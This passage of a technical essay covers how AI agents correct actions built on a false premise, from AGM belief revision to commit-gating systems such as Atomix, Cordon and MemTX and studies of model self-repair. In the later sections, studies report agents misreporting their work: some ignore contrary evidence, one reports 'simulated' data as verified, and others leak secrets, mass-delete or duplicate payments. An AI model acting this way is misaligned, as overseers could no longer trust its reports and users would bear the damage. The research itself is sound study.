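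Del Val later proved the two theories mathematically equivalent in *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* (1994). The practical choice therefore depends on whether an agent can more easily supply reasons or rankings, and Doyle's case for reasons is stronger. An agent has its reason at hand when it draws a conclusion, but to rank that conclusion it must place it relative to every other belief. People also rank beliefs by several standards, such as recency or the authority of the source, and these can conflict. Doyle compares combining these standards to combining voters' preferences, for which Arrow's theorem in economics rules out any fully satisfactory method.

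In Gärdenfors's own example of contraction, a measuring instrument turns out to be faulty, so the beliefs that rested on its readings have to be given up. This too requires knowing which beliefs those were.

### The recovery postulate as a test

Suppose the purchasing agent gives up its belief that B holds a valid certificate, and the certifying body then admits that it had reported the wrong firm. The agent should get its old beliefs back, and the recovery postulate guarantees that it will. It can recover them because it kept enough conditional beliefs. In the last row of the table above, it gave up f but kept "if B holds a valid certificate, its file contains one", so it regains f as soon as it regains c.

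The same mechanism can restore beliefs that should stay retracted. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example about a suspected criminal, which can be adapted to a supplier, B. The agent reads in a forged document that B has a certificate for medical equipment, and so believes that B is certified for something. When it gives up the belief that B is certified for something, it must also give up the belief that B has a certificate for medical equipment. It then learns from a reliable source that B has a certificate for toys. This implies that B is certified for something, so by recovery the agent again believes that B has a certificate for medical equipment.

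A record of reasons gives the right result in both cases. Relabelling restores the old conclusions after the mistaken report, but it leaves out the claim about medical equipment, because the toy certificate supports only the belief that B is certified for something.

Dropping the recovery postulate while keeping belief sets is difficult. The best-known attempt, *severe withdrawal*, links unrelated beliefs. Someone who believes that their car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* should be able to give up either belief and keep the other, but under severe withdrawal, giving up at least one of them means losing the other too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, nobody has found a plausible alternative.

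### Belief bases

A *belief base*, an idea that Sven Ove Hansson did much to develop, is a list of the statements an agent believes in their own right. The agent also believes whatever follows from the list, but only as long as the list implies it. This is a middle course, because the agent has to record which beliefs are basic but not how it derived the others.

Two agents with identical beliefs can revise them differently if they derive them from different basic beliefs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe's basic beliefs are these two statements. Bob's are the first statement and "Ms Smith will vote for it exactly when her party supports it". When they learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects Ms Smith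 to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

Contraction of a belief base needn't satisfy recovery. Hansson replaces recovery with a postulate called *relevance*, under which a statement can be removed only if it helps imply the one being withdrawn. The false claim about medical equipment does not return, because no conditional belief that would restore it remains on the list.

An agent's saved notes are much like a belief base. Suppose both agents save their conclusions, but not their reasons, in one shared memory. The memory also contains the company's rule that it approves and buys from only suppliers with a valid certificate, and the agents never give up that rule. A method called *kernel contraction* can withdraw "B holds a valid certificate" by finding every minimal set of entries that implies it and removing at least one entry from each.

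| Saved entry | Result | Right? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "B is an approved supplier" | Goes, because with the rule it implies a valid certificate | Yes |
| 2. "We should buy 400 units from B" | Goes, for the same reason | Yes |
| 3. "We need the warehouse slot" | Stays | Yes |
| 4. "The customer's goods will arrive on 2 April" | Stays | No |
| 5. "We owe the unrelated invoice" | Stays | Yes |
| 6. "B is our cheapest certified supplier" | Goes, because it implies a valid certificate by itself | Yes |
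| 7. "We should buy $5,000 of goods from B" | Goes, because of the rule | Yes |

Six of the seven results are right, even though no reasons were recorded. One of the six is the second agent's order, which nothing in the memory connects to the note. The theory detects these errors because they conflict with the company's rule, regardless of how the agents came to make them.

The method gets the delivery date wrong because nothing in that entry conflicts with the loss of the certificate. To catch the error, the agent would need another entry, such as "the goods can arrive by then only if we buy from B". The method also gets the slot right partly by luck, since it would have kept the slot even if no other delivery needed it. A method that keeps every entry in which it finds no conflict will tend to retract too little.

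If the certificate turns out to be valid after all, restoring it doesn't restore the approval, the two purchase decisions or the note, because each was saved as a separate entry. If the agent had instead saved the certificate and a rule for approving suppliers, and derived the approval from them, the approval would have come back automatically.

### When the world has changed

So far we have assumed the certificate was invalid from the start, but it could instead have been valid when the agent read it and lapsed later. Katsuno and Mendelzon, in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), argue that these cases need different operations. They use *revision* for new information about an unchanged world and *update* for information that the world has changed, such as a rise in an employee's salary.

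An example adapted from Gärdenfors shows the difference. The agent knows that exactly one of two suppliers, B and C, holds a certificate. If it learns that B has held one all along, it can conclude that C doesn't have one, but if it learns that B obtained one this morning, it can't conclude anything about C. Under the AGM postulates, the agent concludes in both cases that C doesn't have one, because the new fact doesn't contradict anything it believed.

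Update avoids this by working out how each possible state of the world would have changed. Boutilier (1994), in *An Event-Based Abductive Model of Update*, gives the example of Fred, who earns $40,000 and works in either Purchasing or Finance. A database then receives his new salary, $50,000. The most likely explanation is a simple raise if he works in Purchasing and a promotion if he works in Finance. After the update, the database still doesn't show where Fred works, but it implies that he has a higher grade if he is in Finance.

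The agent can keep the two operations separate by attaching a date to every statement. It then believes "B's certificate was valid on 3 March" rather than "B's certificate is valid". If the certificate was never valid, the agent withdraws the dated statement. If the certificate lapsed on 10 March, the agent keeps the statement and adds another about 10 March. Suppose the agent approved B on 3 March and placed the first order on 4 March, and the second agent placed its order on 20 March.

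| When the certificate stopped being valid | First order, $20,000 | Second order, $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 3 March | Wrong when made | Wrong when made |
| 10 March | Right when made | Wrong when made |
| 25 March | Right when made | Right when made |

An order that was right when made may still need cancelling, for instance if the company's rule also covers the supplier's status on the day of delivery. In that case, the reason to cancel is the supplier's new status, and the approval on 3 March needs no correction.

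If the agent chooses the wrong operation, it misjudges the first order. It leaves the order in place if it assumes that a certificate that was never valid has only just lapsed, and it rejects a sound order if it assumes that a certificate that has just lapsed was never valid.

An observation often has more than one possible explanation. A message that B is not on the register could result from a forgery, a missed renewal or a clerical error. Boutilier therefore has the agent find the most likely event that would explain the observation, then work out what else that event would have caused. If a delivery truck is late and the most likely cause is snow, the agent expects other trucks on the same road to be late too. If one of them arrives on time, snow is no longer a plausible explanation. In the same way, a forged certificate would cast doubt on B's other documents, but a missed renewal wouldn't.

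### Repeated corrections

The AGM postulates govern one change at a time. They don't determine how the ranking of beliefs should change afterwards, so they give little guidance to an agent that receives many corrections. Darwiche and Pearl (1997) proposed four further postulates for a revision by p followed by a revision by q:

1. If q implies p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q. More specific news makes the earlier news redundant.
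2. If q implies ¬p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q. News that contradicts the earlier news replaces it completely.
3. If the agent would believe p after learning q alone, it also believes p after learning p and then q.
4. If learning q alone wouldn't lead the agent to reject p, neither does learning p and then q.

The second postulate covers the false alarm about B. The agent starts with K, which contains c. It learns ¬c from the certifying body and a week later learns c. Since c contradicts ¬c, the result is K ∗ c, which equals K because K already contained c. Every old belief returns, this time without the recovery postulate.

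This postulate may undo too much. A certifying body that reverses itself within a week gives some evidence about its reliability, but the postulate leaves the agent's beliefs as if the episode had never happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports wide disagreement over methods of iterated revision.

AGM revision also requires the agent to accept every new statement. That would be dangerous for an agent that reads messages from outside the company, since a competitor could send it a false report about B. Some later versions let the agent reject statements that aren't credible or that conflict with a protected core of beliefs.

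### Theories that include plans

An agent has intentions as well as beliefs. Much of the logic of intention descends from the work of Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, who in 1990 formalized the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of planning. In their theory, a committed agent keeps a goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or never can. The agent can also make the commitment relative to a condition, and may then drop the goal if it comes to believe the condition is false. If its intention to buy from B were relative to the certificate being valid, the agent could drop that intention as soon as it believed the certificate was invalid.

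Yoav Shoham later proposed a simpler picture, which *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective* (2016) adopts. A planner keeps one database of beliefs and another of intended actions, and the theory is about how to keep the two consistent. Icard, Pacuit and Shoham (2010) set out postulates for revising them jointly. The 2016 paper separates *strong* beliefs, which don't depend on the agent's intentions, from *weak* beliefs, which assume the agent will carry out its intentions. For example, "B's certificate is valid" is a strong belief, while "B's goods will arrive on 2 April" is weak if the agent hasn't ordered them yet.

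An agent may have to change its intentions when its strong beliefs change, but changing its intentions affects only its weak beliefs. For example, deciding not to buy from B gives the agent no reason to doubt the certificate.

*Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) treats premises as *preconditions*, statements that must hold when the agent acts. In its theory, beliefs and intentions are coherent as long as the agent can carry out its intended actions with their preconditions satisfied. The paper also provides postulates for repeatedly revising the belief and intention databases.

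Suppose the news about B arrives after the first order but before the second agent places its own. If a valid certificate is a precondition of buying, the second agent can't keep both its new belief and its intention to buy from B. It therefore drops the intention and any weak belief about when those goods will arrive, and the planner looks for another supplier. But if the designer has listed only a working email address as a precondition for writing to the customer, the intention to write stays coherent and the agent promises the wrong date.

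Checking a large plan also takes effort. In *Rational distributed reason maintenance for planning and replanning of large-scale activities*, Doyle and Wellman (1990) propose that an agent revise part of a plan only if it expects to do better by finding and changing that part than by continuing with the plan as it is.

These theories help much less with actions the agent has already taken. Once B has accepted the first order, buying from B is a past event rather than an intention, and the agent's belief that it happened stays true. Both databases can therefore be coherent while $20,000 of goods are on the way, and the coherence condition does not create an intention to cancel the order.

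A designer could add a goal of having no open orders with uncertified suppliers. The planner could then schedule a cancellation, provided B has not yet dispatched the goods. The designer would still have to decide which past actions need such a goal, and how much the company should be willing to pay to reverse them.

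## Holding effects back until premises are checked

Theories of planning help most with actions that an agent hasn't taken yet, because it can simply drop the intention. Designers can keep more actions at that stage by having the agent prepare orders and messages that its software releases only after the premises they depend on have been checked. The case for this is strongest for irreversible effects, such as sending an email to a customer, because no repair can remove it from the customer's inbox.

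### The output commit problem

Engineers first met this problem in groups of computers that recover from crashes by returning to a saved state. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) notes that these systems also interact with an outside world that can't be rolled back. A printer can't take back a character, and a cash machine can't recover the money it has dispensed. If the machine pays out $100 and the system then restarts from a state before the withdrawal, the customer has the money but the account still shows the old balance.

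Before releasing any output, the system must therefore make sure it can recover the state that produced it, whatever fails later. This is the *output commit problem*. The usual solution is to save the state, or a log that can rebuild it, and only then release the output. This adds latency because each output has to wait for the save to finish.

Saving the state protects correct work from a crash, but it also preserves any error in that state. To hide a failure from users, a system must save enough work before each visible output, but it must also discard enough work to remove the error, or the failure will recur. *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery* (Lowell, Chandra and Chen, 2000) found that these requirements conflicted for more than 90% of the application faults studied.

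A purchasing agent that saves its state before ordering from B also saves its belief in the certificate. Guarding against a false premise therefore requires holding effects back until someone has checked the premise, and designers have to decide which checks are enough.

### Atomix

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, present a system that separates running a tool from making its effect final. Each tool has an adapter, a short piece of code that declares what kind of effect the tool has:

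| Class of effect | Example | When the tool runs | If the transaction aborts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, perhaps at a cost | Booking a refundable hotel room | At once | Atomix runs the compensation |
| Bufferable | Changing data in memory | At commit | Atomix discards the change |
| Irreversible | Sending an email | At commit | Atomix discards the email |

For the last two classes, the agent gets a notice that the action is waiting and carries on with its work.

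A transaction groups the reads and effects that must succeed or fail together. When its tool calls have finished, the software that runs the agent *seals* the transaction so that nothing more can be added. If a read or effect arrives after that, Atomix aborts the whole transaction. Without the seal, Atomix could approve a transaction before its list of reads was complete.

The commit rule concerns other work on the same data. Atomix gives reads and effects numbers that show their order, and e(T) is the highest number in transaction T. Each resource r, such as a supplier's record, has a *frontier*, which reaches a number only when every transaction with a lower number that touches r has committed or aborted. T can commit only when

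frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T read or may change.

Suppose transaction 7 reads B's record and queues an email while transaction 6 is still changing that record. The frontier is below 7, so the email waits. When transaction 6 commits, the frontier moves to 7, but the record has changed since transaction 7 read it. Atomix aborts transaction 7, discards the email and tries again with the new record.

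When a transaction aborts, Atomix also compensates for reversible effects, starting with those that depend on others. It reports to the operator anything it couldn't reverse.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on 30 retail customer-service tasks with GPT-4.1, giving every tool call a 30% chance of a fault. Atomix finished 57% of the tasks without leaving stray or duplicate effects. Restoring a checkpoint and replaying from it finished 53%, one task fewer, and six other methods finished between 0% and 7%. Holding effects back made a clearer difference in a test with 500 emails that should not have gone out. Atomix released none, while sagas released 400 and checkpoint replay released 200. All the methods delivered 500 valid emails. Two older techniques also stopped every invalid email but needed more code for each tool.

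These tests concern faults and conflicts between agents, not false beliefs. Atomix doesn't check whether a transaction makes sense, and it committed all 22 of the senseless transactions that Mohammadi and colleagues gave it. It committed none of them after they added a *pre-commit hook*, a test that the designer writes and Atomix runs just before committing. To stop an order from B, the company would have to write a hook that checks the certificate. Adapters can also declare the wrong class of effect, and when they did, Atomix released an irreversible effect in 17 of 200 trials.

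### Cordon

A hook has to determine what an effect depends on. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records these dependencies while the agent works. The system, also called Cordon, treats a whole task as one transaction. File changes go into *shadow state*, a private copy that only the agent can read. Messages and other external actions go into an *outbox*, which stores each one with its destination, content and status. Cordon also records *lineage*, the links from each tool result to whatever the agent later made from it.

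At the end of the task, Cordon checks the files, the outbox and the lineage together. In one example, an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks normal, and the message may not contain the key itself, but the lineage connects the message to the logs, so Cordon can hold it back. If the check succeeds, Cordon copies the file changes into the real workspace and releases the messages. If it fails, Cordon discards both.

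Chen and colleagues built 45 risky workflows, including leaks of secrets, changes to sensitive files and mass deletions. An agent without protection carried out the harmful action in all 45. Versions of existing defences, such as output filters and sandboxes, stopped 14, missed 26 and detected 5 too late. Cordon stopped all 45. Because the workflows match the risks that Cordon's rules cover, the result is good evidence that checking a whole task can reveal these risks when checking a single call often would not. It is weaker evidence about how often Cordon would fail in ordinary use.

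Cordon's rules control where data may go and what untrusted data may change, but they don't check whether a statement is true. A company could add a rule that no order may leave the outbox while its lineage contains an unverified certificate. The rule would work only for tools that Cordon can observe. Cordon can't hold back the effects of a plugin that contacts a supplier directly.

### MemTX

In the supplier case, the false belief reached the second agent through a shared note rather than an email or an order. In *MemTX*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of commit to such notes. They argue that recording an observation and committing to it as a belief should be separate steps, since other agents may act on whatever they find in shared memory.

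In the MemTX system, each record includes its source, the writer's confidence, how long it is valid, who may read it, and the records the agent derived it from. A record can move through five stages: raw, tentative, validated, committed and action-safe. It can also be quarantined, superseded by a newer value, or permanently revoked. Agents that read only committed records don't see another agent's drafts.

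To commit a record, MemTX makes four checks in order:

1. The writer's confidence must be at least 0.6, unless the source has an authority of at least 0.9.
2. The current time must fall within the record's period of validity.
3. The record must not conflict with another value for the same fact. If a rival value was committed after the transaction began, the new record fails. Otherwise the source with more authority wins, and a tie between different sources goes to a person.
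4. None of the records from which it derives may be facing revocation.

A passing record becomes committed. It becomes action-safe only if the transaction was opened for a task with effects outside the system.

A gate then controls only irreversible tool calls. It blocks a call while tentative records, including the agent's own drafts, exist outside the transaction's starting snapshot. In transactions opened for outside effects, a stronger form of the gate also requires the snapshot to contain at least one action-safe record.

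When someone revokes a belief, MemTX follows the recorded links to everything derived from it. It revokes derived beliefs and quarantines summaries and shared copies until an agent can rebuild them from sound sources. It marks reversible actions for compensation and logs irreversible ones as leaked.

Li and colleagues checked their program on every possible sequence of up to ten steps in a small version with four records and three transactions. In 5,530,160 distinct states, they found no case in which the gate opened wrongly or the repair missed a recorded descendant. Earlier in their verification work, they had found a bug in which aborting a transaction left some derived records in place.

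They then compared MemTX with eight other methods on 90 tasks. Of these, 60 contained a trap and 30 were legitimate work that a method shouldn't block. A harder set of 56 tasks combined several problems. The table shows the share of tasks that each model completed correctly.

| Model | MemTX, 90 tasks | Best other method | MemTX, 56 harder tasks | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 96% | 82% | 88% | 68% |
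| Qwen2.5-14B | 81% | 68% | 52% | 45% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94% | 83% | 89% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92% | 81% | 91% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 93% | 77% |

In a separate test with 24 refund decisions, none of the five models made a harmful refund with MemTX. With the best of the other methods, GPT-5.5 still caused harm in a quarter of cases, so a stronger model didn't remove the need for the checks. Li and colleagues wrote the tasks and rebuilt most of the competing systems themselves, which may favour their design.

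The MemTX paper acknowledges that the system repairs only what the agents have recorded. In one group of the harder tasks, agents copied private information into a shared summary without naming the source, and every method failed every task with every model. MemTX also only logs compensation, so it would note that the company should cancel B's order but wouldn't cancel it. Each tool is classified in advance as reversible or not, though an order may stop being cancellable once the goods leave.

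A more basic weakness of the strong gate is that it requires one action-safe belief but doesn't require the action to depend on that belief. For example, a verified delivery address would be enough to let through an email about B's certificate. The five models' results above come from tests that used only the weaker form.

A convincing forgery could also pass all four checks, since none involves contacting the certifying body. If the body later reported the fault, MemTX would mark the warehouse slot for release along with everything else derived from the order, because it follows every link from a revoked record without checking whether the slot is still needed for the unrelated delivery.

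### Delay and false blocking

The checks can be quick. In Cordon's 45 workflows, the mean time per task rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when a reviewer approved every risky action. On benchmarks of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it. The longer delays come from waiting for outside parties, such as a certifying body that takes days to answer.

An agent can keep working while its premises are checked. *TomasuLLM* (2026) describes a system that runs likely tool calls early in a private copy of the environment. Before making the results visible, it checks that the agent actually requests the action and that the data it used is still current. But the more work an agent does this way, the more it loses if the premise turns out to be false.

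Some designs limit the delay instead. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), a check can send a proposed change back to the model twice, after which the system carries out the next proposal unchecked. This prevents endless blocking, but it's a poor rule for irreversible effects, because the system will carry out a mistake that the agent proposes three times in a row.

False blocking depends on what the check compares. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested three kinds of guard on a database that changed between an agent's reading it and acting. All three stopped every unsafe write in the main test, but they treated harmless changes very differently:

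| The guard blocks the action if | Harmless changes blocked | Actions completed safely, all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 29% |
| The record that the agent read has changed | 80% | 38% |
| A condition that the action needs no longer holds | 0% | 74% |

If B changed its telephone number, the guard in the middle row would stop the order unnecessarily. The guard in the last row would check only the certificate and let the order through. But this guard can check only the conditions someone has listed, and it caught none of the five hazards that Zheng and colleagues left off the list. If the list for B included only the certificate, the guard would let the order through even if B had gone bankrupt.

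A strict gate can stop legitimate work. When Li and colleagues applied MemTX's strong gate to every transaction in a memory that had no action-safe records yet, the models completed 13 to 17 fewer of the 56 harder tasks. The loss almost disappeared once the existing records had become action-safe.

### Premises that fail after the check

A check can approve a false premise if it relies on the same source as the agent. In *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had two checks vote on unsafe actions, many of which rested on outdated data. Two different models that read the same source both approved 62.9% of the unsafe actions. When one of them read an independent source, the figure fell to 22.9%. Using the same model for both checks, with one reading an independent source, gave 33.3%, so using different sources mattered more than using different models.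 The models were small and made many mistakes, so the exact rates won't carry over to stronger models, but the reason for the difference will still apply, because no model can find a revocation that its source doesn't contain.

For the supplier case, this means that a second model should consult the certifying body's register, not reread the certificate in B's file.

A premise can also change after a correct check. In 36 of the tests by Zheng and colleagues, another program changed the data just after the last check. Every method that relied only on earlier checks let through the same 12 unsafe effects. A guard that tested all the conditions inside the same database transaction as the action let through no unsafe effects in 216 tests.

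The company can't use such a guard for its purchase, because the register belongs to the certifying body and the order book to B. It can check the register immediately before ordering, which cuts the gap between check and order from days to seconds. It still can't detect a fault that the certifying body hasn't discovered.

### Delayed deletion

Delayed deletion holds back an effect with much less work. The service accepts the command, schedules the permanent removal for later and lets the user cancel until then. Nobody has to record why the agent requested the deletion or check its premises in advance.

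Railway, the host in the PocketOS incident, now delays all volume deletions by 48 hours. Simplified code that Abdelwahab published calculates when the deletion should happen and marks the volume. The user gets an email with a link to restore it.

A fixed delay works well if people notice the mistake before it ends. It suits deletion if the data becomes unavailable when the delay starts, because people can then notice it's missing while they can still get it back. The rental firms noticed their bookings were missing the next morning, well within 48 hours. Holding an email for two days would give no such warning, because a customer wouldn't notice the absence of a message they weren't expecting.

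The delay can also confuse users. Railway customer meirelon (*Detached volumes can't be deleted*) saw that some volumes were still listed after deletion, concluded that the command had failed, and kept repeating it. An agent could make the same mistake and then look for a more forceful way to delete the data. The service should therefore report the volume as "scheduled for deletion" and give the date.

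### Holding back in the supplier case

Suppose the certifying body takes two days to confirm B's certificate, and the company holds back every effect that depends on the certificate until then. Suppose also that the agents record their reasons correctly and that shared memory hides unconfirmed notes.

| Step | During the two days | After the body reports that the certificate is invalid |
|---|---|---|
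| 1. Approval of B | Provisional | The agent drops it |
| 2. Order for $20,000 | Waits in the outbox | The agent discards it and pays no fee |
| 3. Warehouse slot | The agent books it at once for the unrelated delivery | It stays |
| 4. Email | Waits | It goes out when another supplier has accepted the order, with the right date |
| 5. Unrelated invoice | The agent pays it at once | The payment stands |
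| 6. Note about B | Hidden from the second agent | The agent drops it |
| 7. Order for $5,000 | The second agent has no note to act on | It never places the order with B |

Every step ends correctly, and the company saves the $2,500 in cancellation fees. If the agents hadn't recorded which steps depended on the certificate, the company would have had to hold every step. The creditor would then have waited two days for its money, and another firm might have taken the slot.

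Atomix would treat B's order as reversible at a cost and send it immediately, so cancelling it would cost $2,000. To avoid the fee, the designer would have to classify the order as irreversible.

Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how often certificates are invalid and how late the company would otherwise find out. If one in 100 is invalid and the company would always find out in time to cancel, waiting saves an average of 1% of $2,500, or $25 per purchase. Two days without the goods could easily cost more. If the company would find out only after delivery, it could lose the full $25,000, so the average saving could be as much as $250.

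The two-day wait works here because the certifying body already knows that the certificate is invalid. If it had discovered the fault a month later, it would have confirmed the certificate on the second day. The company would then have released the email, the note and both orders, and would have had to repair them afterwards.

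## Leaving the repair to the model

Most agents have none of the mechanisms described so far. Their software keeps the history of the job in the model's context, adds any error message or correction, and lets the model decide what to do next. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the typical design for failed tool calls, where the software returns the error text and relies on the model to retry or rethink. For a false premise, a manager would write "B's certificate is invalid" into the purchasing agent's context and ask the agent to put things right.

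There are good reasons to leave the repair to the model. It needs only the history and the correction, while tracing, truth maintenance and compensation all need somebody to prepare something before the error, such as a log of reads or a cancellation for each tool. The model can work out connections that nobody wrote down, such as the link between B's order and the delivery date promised to the customer. It can also check the delivery schedule before giving up the warehouse slot, or ask B to waive its fee. If the company switches to a better model, the repairs should improve without changes to its other software.

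### Errors that agents fix unaided

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs of agents using websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of them (52%) without outside help, often within a few steps. In one run, an agent searching for a flight typed the departure city into the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake at the next step, and reopened the airline's site three steps later.

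In 172 cases, the agent recovered without showing that it had recognised the error. It carried on with the task until the problem was gone. A repair that follows recorded dependencies can't do this, because somebody has to identify the bad premise first.

*ParaRecover* (2026) supports the same conclusion. The models it tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged below 70 on a test of locating and recovering from errors in tool use, yet every model completed more than 89% of the tasks. A model can evidently get round an error by replanning, even when it hasn't properly diagnosed the error.

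That is enough if only the final result matters, but the purchasing company's agent could buy 400 units from a certified supplier and still leave the order with B in force. The errors Duan and colleagues studied were also often easier to notice than a forged certificate, which looks like a valid one. Text in the wrong box, for example, is visible on the screen.

### Evidence that agents didn't use

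*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traces 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems back to the earliest error that led to each failure. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7 of them. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and continued unchanged. One checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms in question as verified.

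The agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or replanning. None of these responses fully removed the faulty state, and only 4 removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the problem came back in another form. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so a restored agent would have encountered it again.

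The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out runs in which an agent read contrary evidence and succeeded, and it can't show how often agents use such evidence in general. The annotator was a model, Anthropic's Claude, and Wang and colleagues report no check of its labels by a human annotator. They did compare its choice of the original error with existing human labels of the decisive mistake, and the two were within one step of each other in 52 of 88 runs.

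The systems came from collections published in 2025, so newer models may ignore less. But the tasks were questions and programming jobs that changed no outside system, so removing the faulty state meant only correcting beliefs and plans, with no orders to cancel.

### Telling the model about its error

In the supplier case, a manager tells the agent about the problem, so the agent doesn't have to notice it. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested how much being told helps. They collected 129 errors that agents had made in ordinary tasks, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line, and restored the exact situation just after each one. Twelve models then continued from there with four levels of help. A full recovery meant correcting the error, damaging nothing else and finishing the task. If the task involved a user, the model also had to tell the user about the error,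 follow the rules and make no false claims.

| What the model was told | GPT-6.1-sol: corrected the error | GPT-6.1-sol: recovered fully | All models: corrected the error | All models: recovered fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| An earlier action was an error | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Which action it was | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| What the action changed and how to repair it | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

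The rates are low partly because the test is hard. No available action could fix 15 of the errors, and Dokme and colleagues knew of no fix for another 57. But even on the customer-service and scripted tasks with a known fix, the best model, given a repair plan, fully recovered only 54% of the time. Simpler help did raise GPT-6.1-sol's rate of full recovery in customer service, from 21% with no help to 24% with a notice and 29% with the location of the error.

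Telling most models only that something was wrong, though, made almost no difference. They needed information on what the action had changed and how to reverse it, which is roughly what a dependency record and a list of compensations would provide. A company can both keep records and rely on the model by giving the model those records.

Task completion also isn't a reliable test of whether the agent repaired the error. In AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, 40 of the 84 runs that completed the task left the original error in place, and some of those left a duplicate payment.

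### Correcting or cleaning the history

A long history full of mistakes can mislead a model, so some systems delete or rewrite failed steps. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested what such edits do. They used a benchmark in which an agent fills the slots of a grid, such as the meals in a weekly plan, by looking up values with tools. They stopped agents 319 times, just after one had saved a wrong value, edited the history but left the wrong value in place, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. They then scored the share of up to three unfinished slots, usually including the wrong one, that held the right value at the end.

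| History given to the new model | Slots right at the end |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50% |
| Unchanged, plus a note of the same length with no useful content | 51% |
| Unchanged, plus a truthful note naming the mistake and giving the right value | 66% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had saved the right value | 44% |

The last two histories both contained the right value, so the model could have copied it from either. But the rewritten history also showed the slot as finished while the grid still held the wrong value, so the model had little reason to revisit the slot. That explains some of the loss, but about two thirds of it came from other slots, and Pakhomov and colleagues don't know why.

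The truthful note helped largely because it contained the right answer. In a separate run, a note with only the right value improved results by about 12 points over the unchanged history, compared with 16 for the full note. A note that identified the mistake but gave no replacement had no clear effect. Most models in SecondChance responded similarly when they learned only that an action was wrong.

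In the second experiment, which used AppWorld, Pakhomov and colleagues stopped an agent just after it had changed a database. They then separately varied the *receipt* (the tool's reply in the history) and the state of the database. The receipt showed either success or failure, and the database either kept the change or was returned to its earlier state. A new model then tried to finish the task.

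| | Receipt reports success | Receipt reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Database contains the change | 49% of tasks completed | 38% |
| Database doesn't contain the change | 28% | 45% |

Models did better when the receipt matched the database. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 combined, a success receipt improved results by 10 points when the change was in the database and worsened them by 17 when it wasn't. Six of the eight models tested clearly showed the same dependence. False failure receipts also caused duplicates. In tasks where the original step had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false failure receipt, compared with 4% when the receipt correctly reported success. The failure receipt explicitly said that no data had changed, so its wording may account for part of the effect.

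UndoBench shows the same danger when a confirmation gets lost on the way back. Two small Llama models caused duplicate effects in 53% of trials when the software simply retried the call.

Neither experiment tested deleting a step outright, but they suggest that deletion is dangerous when the step's action is still in effect. If the company removes the order with B from the agent's history while B still has the order, the agent will probably buy the goods again, as it did after the rollback. The history should keep the order, with a note that the certificate was invalid, and add the cancellation once B confirms it.

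If software can restore the outside state, it can roll back the agent's history with it. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores the agent's context and its environment to the same point but keeps information from the failed attempt. It succeeded more often than the methods in the paper's comparison.

Keeping a false premise in the context can also cause errors, even when a later statement corrects it. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four numbered statements, one containing the answer and three unrelated, and told them that later statements replace earlier ones. When they replaced one of the unrelated statements with an outdated version of the answer, accuracy fell from 100% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 88% for the newer and larger Qwen3-14B. The test exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the outdated statements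 often matched common knowledge and the new ones contradicted it. For example, one new statement named Thomas Kyd instead of Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*. Marking the old statement as withdrawn wherever it appears is safer than relying on the model to notice the order.

### Conclusions with other support

A model that accepts the correction can still retract too much. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tests this with a rule: choose the candidate who has priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody has priority. If B has both priority and the highest score, B is still the right choice after the user withdraws the statement that B has priority. In other cases, another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

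They ran this test and three adapted reasoning benchmarks on ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy when the models answered directly, then accuracy when they wrote a short explanation first.

| Task | Before the withdrawal | Answer should stay the same | Answer should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority and scores | 100% | 47%, then 75% | 93%, then 92% |
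| Keeping track of changing facts (bAbI) | 76% | 65%, then 80% | 56%, then 80% |
| Logic (FOLIO) | 63% | 31%, then 54% | 81%, then 81% |
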